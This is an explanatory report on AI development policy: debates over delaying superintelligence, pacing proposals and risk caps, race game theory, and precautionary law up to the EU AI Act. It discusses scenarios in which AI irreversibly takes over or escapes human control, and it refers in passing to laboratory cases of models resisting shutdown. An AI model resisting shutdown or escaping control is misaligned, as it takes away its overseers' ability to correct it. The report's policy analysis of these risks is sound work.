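In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out what many people want for the world after their death. Häggström cares about future generations and doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who already exist. He argues that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels young people's wish to save their grandparents.

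Even a modest concern for later generations would lead people to wait much longer. One reader of Bostrom's paper tested the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect everyone who comes after them. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

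Bostrom replied to such critics that he does not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He added that governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to foreigners alive today. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether they exist at all.

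Häggström also wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom writes that his analysis implies no particular policy, but sums it up with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

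Another objection is that the model adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. A plan that killed 97 percent of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would also pass the simplest test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost nobody would approve of it. Some readers also pointed out that success might benefit only a few powerful people, and that a badly designed AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

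Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that progress in ordinary medicine would justify a longer delay, but he thinks it has been slow so far. If medicine cut the death rate by 90 percent, the best delay in the same case would rise from nine years to 32, and the risk at launch would be below 2 percent. People who want longer lives therefore have a reason to fund medical research as well as AI safety.

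### How faster growth could lower the total risk

Another argument against delay holds even if future generations count. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Suppose a society faces a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until it develops a protective technology. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is about 5 percent.

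Growth can also lower risk by making people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. The yearly risk may then rise before it falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's original model, faster growth can raise the yearly risk and still lower the total, because society spends fewer years at risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

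The argument that faster growth reduces risk depends on several conditions. Stagnation must itself carry some risk, because otherwise growth could not reduce it. Richer societies must also spend more on safety, which they may fail to do if the companies creating the danger do not bear all of the resulting harm. Finally, the risk per month must not rise more than in proportion to the speed of progress. If going twice as fast made each month four times as dangerous, halving the number of months would still double the total risk.

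In an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argued for speeding up all sectors together. This does not imply that speeding up AI alone would reduce risk, since the technologies that protect people from AI might not keep pace. Someone could accept their argument and still want to slow AI while speeding up vaccines and AI safety research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes this approach, known as differential technological development, but warns that it may require more coordination than countries can achieve.

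### Four ways to pace development

People who favour delay also disagree about its form. The AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. This would require an international agreement. In August the group described what the United States could do alone to pace AI, meaning to limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

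- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models and use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they must publish.
- Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government sets a cap, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month.

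Fixed shares of compute are easier to check than a risk estimate, but auditors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Publishing the results reduces the incentive to cheat, because competitors would benefit from them too. However, fixed shares add most of the extra time at lower levels of capability. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and better AI systems can help with safety research.

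The group thinks a risk cap would be best if the government could run it well. A company could then advance quickly when it had a strong safety case and would have to slow down otherwise. But the cap would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

A cap of 1 percent a month is also far from safe. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 40 percent. The AI Futures Project contrasts its cap with US aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

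The 40 percent comes from the group's worked example. In it, companies at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks, and the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 percent. Risk caps lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the United States could delay by roughly a year on its own without losing its lead.

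### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A government may want to promise both that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind schedule. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both promises. In the model, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model. The hazard is

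(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the one-year lead from the AI Futures Project's example. The ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake at any level.

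Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Gan estimates that each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if all compute goes to safety research. The work therefore takes at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

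In Gan's solution, the developer spends the first 12 months on safety alone and then carries out the development it would have done at full speed, with every advance arriving exactly 12 months late. The delayed work takes a smaller share of compute because the total keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, the developer has four times as much after a year. Capability research that would have needed half of its compute then needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

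This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If it is between 57 and 69 percent as productive, Gan does not know whether another policy could keep them. The table compares the results.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Loss of customer services over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
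| Full speed | 100% | None | 75% |
| 12 months of safety work, then all spare compute for safety | 69% | 13% | 8% |
| The same policy | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of compute for safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |

The loss of 13 percent over five years is small partly because customers receive full service again once development is complete. For the first 30 months they would receive nothing. Few companies could survive that without outside money, and Gan does not model how they would pay their bills.

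The main inputs to these results are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the results are not forecasts. Gan chose a productivity value that would make a 12-month pause cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, as in the group's example. At that value, a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The 8 percent result therefore follows partly from assuming that safety research works well, and cannot be evidence that it does.

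If safety research does not work at all, several pacing rules raise the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise it by about 5 percentage points, because developers would spend longer with dangerous models. Limiting AI research to older models would raise it by 17 points. Rules based on learning, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, address uncertainty about the technology's dangers, but here the main uncertainty is whether safety research works.

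The best time to pause also depends on how much safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. Gan finds that if all of it does, a 12-month pause works best at the start, cutting the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom's later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Even then, the best late pause leaves a 27 percent risk, against 30 percent for an early one. A late pause may also begin after the risk has passed the ceiling.

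People who think the 75 percent figure is much too high can still use part of the analysis. If they lower the full-speed risk and the ceiling in the same proportion, the productivity needed to keep both promises does not change. But Gan assumes that developers obey the rules, that regulators can measure the hazard, and that the rival does not react. A rival might speed up when it saw the leader slow down, which could shorten the lead to less than 12 months.

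Some extra safety work would require no delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), considers moving compute from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk started at 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. This is much less protection than a year of safety work provides, but the leader would keep its entire lead.

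## Why states and companies take too little care on their own

A developer that gives up a year of sales for safety research pays the whole cost and may lose its lead, while the protection reaches everyone, including rivals that spent nothing. Economists call this a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Everyone is therefore tempted to free-ride, or enjoy the benefit while others pay. Governments overcome this at home with taxes and laws. No world government can impose these on countries, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

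Some safety work pays for itself. Making a chatbot's answers reliable, for example, attracts customers. Companies have much less reason to pay for work that mainly protects outsiders. That work has the features of a global public good, which is how Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025).

### Whose effort counts

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts global public goods into three types by whose effort determines how much the world gets. AI safety includes all three.

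| Type | What determines the supply | Example | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's contributions added together | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Lowering the combined risk from many systems |
| Weakest link | Whoever does least | Eradicating a disease | Keeping every dangerous system under human control |
| Single best effort | Whoever does most | Discovering a vaccine | Discovering and publishing a way to make AI reliably do what people intend |

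Safety that depends on a single best effort is usually the easiest to obtain. If a safety method costs $10 billion to discover and is worth $15 billion to the United States alone, the United States has reason to pay for it whatever other countries do. If the method is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries, none will pay for it alone, but all ten can still gain by sharing the cost. Countries have funded large physics laboratories this way.

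Weakest-link goods, such as safety from dangerous systems, need everyone's cooperation. One laboratory can solve a safety problem and publish its method, but the method protects people from a dangerous system only if that system's developer uses it, so any laboratory that doesn't can still put people at risk. A developer that expects another to be careless also has less reason to be careful itself.

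### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. They share it if they act alike, but a developer that races against a cautious rival takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both are cautious, 10 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. A catastrophe costs each developer 200 and destroys the prize. A developer that races alone can expect

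0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0. The table gives one developer's expected result.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 50 | −20 |
| Race | 70 | 0 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival takes care, racing yields 70 instead of 50, and if the rival races, it yields 0 instead of −20. Both developers therefore race and end up with 0, although each would have had 50 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

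The dilemma disappears if the catastrophe is bad enough. Suppose each developer loses L if it happens. Against a cautious rival, racing is worth 90 − 0.1L and caution 50. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 40 − 0.2L and caution −0.1L. Caution is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does once L passes 400. Between 200 and 400, both developers race even though each expects a net loss. If L is 300, for example, racing against a racing rival is worth −20 and caution −30.

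Disagreement about the danger can therefore block an agreement. Suppose one developer puts the loss from a catastrophe at 500 and the other at 200. The more worried developer will be cautious whatever the other does, so the other can race and expect a result of 70. It has no reason to sign an agreement that would give it only 50. The worried developer could threaten to race too, but the threat would not be credible, because by its own estimate racing would lower its result from −50 to −60.

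In the bleaker model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out, so even an enormous catastrophe does not deter anyone. The same would happen in the example if the risk were 20 percent whenever anyone raced. A developer whose rival was racing would then face the same danger whether or not it raced, so it would always race for its share of the prize. The example has a threshold of 400 only because each developer's caution removes some of the risk.

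*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. The table leaves out the second effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. If the rival would race with a probability of 20 percent when the developer is cautious, caution is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 36. Racing is worth less than that if it raises the rival's probability of racing above about 49 percent. This effect gives no reason for caution to a government that thinks its rival will race at full speed regardless, so the choice depends heavily on what each side believes about the other.

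### When repetition helps

Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose the two developers play the same round again and again, and each is cautious until the other races, then races forever. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. Staying cautious is worth 50 in every round. Racing brings 70 once and 0 afterwards. Caution is at least as good when

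50 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 70

This holds when d is at least 20/70, or about 29 percent. So even fairly impatient developers could restrain themselves without a treaty or a regulator.

However, d also includes the chance that there will be another round. If both developers know which round is the last, they will race in it because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, or in any earlier round. If they do not know, the threat of punishment works only if another round is likely enough. A developer that gives next year 95 percent of this year's weight will hold back only if it thinks next year's round has at least a 30 percent chance of happening. A developer that expects the next model to settle the race for good may put the chance lower.

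It is even worse if a developer that wins one round keeps the whole prize in all later rounds, because its rival can then no longer punish it, and caution is not the better choice however patient the developer is. Slow detection also weakens the threat of punishment. If the rival took four rounds to notice the racing and each of them brought 70, d would have to be at least 73 percent for caution to be the better choice.

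Punishment becomes harder as more parties are involved. Barrett argues that a threat must be severe enough to deter and also credible, meaning that those who make it would be better off carrying it out. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to stop cleaning it if the other stops. When many countries cooperate, abandoning the effort to punish one of them would hurt all the rest. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States declined to join, so the United States lost little by staying out.

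### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

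When no team knows any capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the right-hand side is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams take more risks when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when capability matters less compared with cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 2.

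| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect of being behind. A leader that knows a rival is close cannot be very cautious without risking its lead. Letting every team know every capability can be safer or more dangerous than letting each know only its own, and it is safer if capability matters little and enmity is low.

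The result is a weak argument for secrecy, because the teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what their rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust the teams would need for any agreement.

### Companies that can watch each other and stop

Two models from 2026 allow companies to respond. One of them, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

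In their model, two companies advance a technology until they decide to stop for good, and a disaster would end all profits. Only further development is dangerous, as with step hazard. When the risk is low, each company keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other does too, so they face a coordination problem and need only trust each other to stop.

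If two competing companies can each see immediately when the other stops development, neither will continue past the point where the hazard equals the rate at which further development would raise its profits if its rival stood still. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have nothing to gain from continuing. This safeguard is modest because the companies consider only the profits they would lose themselves. If another year of development would raise profits by 30 percent, they might not stop until the hazard reached about 30 percent a year.

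Even this limit can disappear if companies are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The first company to stop falls behind while its rival continues unaware, so both may race until disaster is certain. To stop, each company must also believe that its rival is willing to do the same. Both race to disaster when this trust is low and probably stop when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse because each company waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast detection solves this problem.

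*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and resume development. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only while the leading company's capability is ahead of that knowledge. At low levels of danger, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither company gains by changing its own plan. At high levels, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and the companies' expectations of each other determine which one occurs.

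One condition shows when the companies would earn more by keeping level with safety than by racing. Let k be the rate at which both companies' profits grow if both race, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed. Pacing together is better for both when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × k

If racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing becomes more profitable than racing once the effective hazard of racing reaches 10 percent a year. Companies that also cared about harm to others would switch to pacing at a lower hazard.

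The threat that both will race later helps sustain restraint now, as in the repeated game. Faster safety progress and more patience also help sustain pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as development at full speed. A delay between building a model and revealing it makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal models. This conflicts with Armstrong's result mainly because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis have time to respond to openness with restraint.

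### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical number, companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

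This may explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everyone can make each company better off, although critics warn that such rules may mainly protect the current leaders. In the model, limiting computing power does not always reduce the risk. More resources per company can lower the risk when there are few competitors, because they leave room for safety work, but raise it when there are many. If one company could credibly commit to caution, its rivals would slow down too, and a careful public project could have a similar effect.

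*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that if every developer followed one well-chosen rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.8 percent, from the 75 percent that the AI Futures Project gives for development at full speed. A racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 percent, 33 times the cut that would justify the same delay under the common rule. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. These numbers depend on the same unmeasured inputs as other calculations based on that scenario, but racing is much more dangerous than common restraint in both versions.

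### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no selfish motive can take too many risks when any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

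Suppose N people each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each independently have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 percent, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. The most optimistic judgement decides the outcome, even if the average judgement is sound. If all ten relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10 percent. Real developers probably fall somewhere in between.

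Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies for the unilateralist's curse. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this takes time and may spread dangerous information. Another is for each person to correct for the curse privately by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of their model, if only one person can act, that person should proceed if the estimated benefit is above zero. With four people, each should proceed only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

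The third remedy is to defer to a group, a law or a vote, even when one privately disagrees. If the ten developers needed six votes for a release, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65 percent to about 0.015 percent, again assuming independent errors. But a developer who does not accept the vote can ignore the result. It is also unclear who should vote, since a release may affect millions of people who could not have built the model.

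Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem. If each of the ten had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a beneficial model to be dangerous, at least one would block it 65 percent of the time. Deference can also suppress useful dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Their case is strongest for irreversible actions, such as publishing a model's weights, because a group that wrongly waits can usually change its mind.

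### Experiments on avoiding a catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes people cooperate. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version.

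The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. In some groups they knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss. In others the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after they had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss or only that it would fall between €10 and €20.

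| What the students knew | Average chips contributed | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold only | 156 | All ten avoided it |
| Loss only | 77 | None avoided it |
| Neither | 80 | None avoided it |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold did. All 20 groups with an unknown threshold ended in catastrophe. In 16 of them, the students contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of the students gave at least what they had pledged, but when it was unknown, about four in five gave less than they had pledged.

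The payoffs explain the difference. If nine students have each given 15 chips towards a known threshold of 150, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that such an agreement enforces itself, because anyone who breaks it brings on the catastrophe. When the threshold is unknown, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point. Including the small payment made for every chip, each one is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group. The expensive chips cost €1, so each student wants the others to buy them, and the students again face a prisoner's dilemma.

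With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply around this kind of dividing line, as they had predicted.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

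Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, so AI developers are in a similar position to the groups that failed. They may all agree that some level of capability is too dangerous, while each still thinks its own next step is probably safe. The finding about the size of the loss also suggests that persuading companies that a catastrophe would be terrible may achieve little if they still do not know what would cause it.

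Unlike the ten students, who were equals and made a single decision, the few companies and governments that lead AI development are unequal and can respond to each other for years. That may make restraint easier, provided they can see what the others are doing and no lead becomes permanent. But the students' contributions were added together, so one student could make up for another's shortfall. If a single escaped system could cause the catastrophe, the other developers' care could not make up for one developer's carelessness.

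Governments could set a clear limit themselves, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. But if exceeding the limit did not itself cause a disaster, fear of disaster would not keep governments within it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the payoffs instead, for example with trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty. In the two-developer race, a penalty of more than 20 for racing would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did.

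Research on where the danger begins could also help, even though it is unlikely to find an exact threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. A vague warning may therefore lead companies to take some extra care, but probably much less than the danger calls for.

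## Who must prove what: precaution in law and in AI safety rules

When nobody can prove either that a technology is dangerous or that it is safe, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator bears it, the technology goes ahead until somebody demonstrates harm, whereas if the developer bears it, the technology stays off the market until somebody demonstrates safety. Most laws fall somewhere in between, as do the rules that governments and companies have written for AI.

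### Precaution in European and American law

The European Union's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy but do not define it. In 2000 the European Commission issued a communication on how to apply it, which said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, take account of costs and benefits, and be revised when the science changes. The Commission added that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis", a passage that Druzin and colleagues cite in arguing for AI regulation. EU judges have since extended the principle from the environment to health and consumer safety.

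The *Pfizer* judgment of 2002 shows how much evidence a European regulator needs. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread from the animals to people. The EU's scientific advisers had thought the evidence too weak for a ban, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. The court upheld the ban. It held that regulators need not wait until a risk is fully apparent but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. They must first have scientists assess the risk as thoroughly as possible, and if they reject the scientists' advice, they need scientific reasons of comparable weight.

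A European regulator has to show that a risk is plausible, but once it has, uncertainty does not prevent a restriction. An AI rule based only on thought experiments would probably fail this test, while one that cited laboratory cases of models resisting shutdown would have a better chance.

American agencies usually have to show more. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that would have cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high doses, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not estimated how many workers it harmed at 10 parts per million. The leading opinion said that the agency first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would not be significant and that a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be. The old limit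 stayed in force until 1987, when the agency adopted the lower one after estimating the risk.

Under the benzene case, agencies may lean towards caution when interpreting uncertain data, but they still need enough data to estimate the risk. Nobody has such data for an AI catastrophe. An agency working under a similar statute could struggle to justify limits on AI even if most of its staff thought the danger was real.

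American law, however, does not assign the burden of proof consistently. A company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But in 1976 a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency reduce the lead in petrol without proof that lead from petrol had already harmed anyone, because the statute referred to endangering health. The burden depends on what Congress wrote for each product, and Congress could choose either approach for AI.

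### What international courts have accepted

International courts have endorsed precaution most firmly where a treaty already mentions it or where the subject is the environment. The usual example of judicial reluctance is the World Trade Organization's 1998 ruling on the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada had challenged. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment and that the precautionary principle did not excuse this failure. The judges wrote that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law.

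The same ruling allows governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. WTO food safety rules also permit provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more receptive to precaution. In 2011 its seabed chamber advised that states sponsoring mining companies must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is incomplete. Ignoring such indications would breach their duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm, known as due diligence. In 2024 the tribunal advised that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Neither opinion reversed the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice had expressly declined to do so in 2010, when Argentina complained about pulp mills that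 Uruguay had authorised on a shared river.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even though no treaty on the subject exists. Their argument has four steps:

1. Precaution has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.
2. The warnings from AI experts meet its condition of serious or irreversible damage, so disagreement among scientists is no excuse for inaction.
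3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
4. Human rights bodies already apply this duty to threats that are uncertain or far off.

If all four hold, a state must keep assessing the danger and pass laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of AI development. The right to life matters to the argument for two reasons. First, human rights courts and committees can hear complaints, whereas someone who relied on precaution alone might find no tribunal with the power to decide the case. Second, human rights law binds states, not companies, so it can reach private AI developers only through a state's duty to protect life. The duty may also extend across borders, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious harm abroad that originates in their territory.

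The first step is weaker than the article suggests. A treaty binds only the states that join it. A rule binds other states as custom only if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. The seabed chamber saw only "a trend towards" making precaution customary, and in 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had recognised it as custom. Dozens of environmental treaties contain the principle, but governments may have written it into each one because they did not think it bound them otherwise.

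It is harder still to show that the principle extends beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and on genetically modified organisms, the WTO's food safety rules, and the EU's case law on health. But the treaties cover named hazards, and the EU cases bind only EU members. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who holds that precaution in general international law still applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that environmental law was always about protecting people, since the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns". This is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that they have done so.

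The right to life partly avoids the problem, because it covers more than pollution. But the cases that apply it to unrealised dangers mostly concern hazards that officials understood. One was a rubbish tip near Istanbul, where an expert report had warned of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. In cases about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and immediate risk" to life. The UN Human Rights Committee has gone further and considered rising seas that might threaten islanders in Australia in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but did not find a violation of their right to life. The committee endorsed a "precautionary approach" in its general guidance on the right to life, but it was discussing environmental damage.

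The United States and China lead AI development, but they are also the hardest states to reach through human rights law. Neither is a party to the European or the American human rights convention. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the global treaty that protects the right to life, but has not ratified it. A claim against either government would have to rely heavily on customary law, where the argument is weakest.

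A duty to protect life could also be used to challenge restrictions on AI. UNESCO encourages states to use AI to protect health, and a patient might argue that a ban on medical AI endangered her life. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes of unknown probability. They also note that human rights courts let states choose their own means of protection. But this discretion makes the duty easy to satisfy, and a government that studied the risk and passed a reporting law might well have done enough.

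They would go further and require AI developers to prove safety, keeping products off the market until people fully understand the potential adverse effects. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. Taken literally, it would also stop the release of every current model, since no developer fully understands one. Their reason for shifting the burden is stronger than the standard they propose. In 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice wrote in dissent that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. AI companies certainly hold most of the information about the dangers of their models.

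Precaution would give a government good arguments for defending AI restrictions based on respected but disputed science if another country brought a trade complaint. It is much less likely to succeed as the basis for a case against a government that does nothing.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Lawmakers have so far preferred to give developers duties once a model passes a threshold, without requiring them to prove that it is safe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees, so the developer bears the burden of proof on this narrow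 point. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

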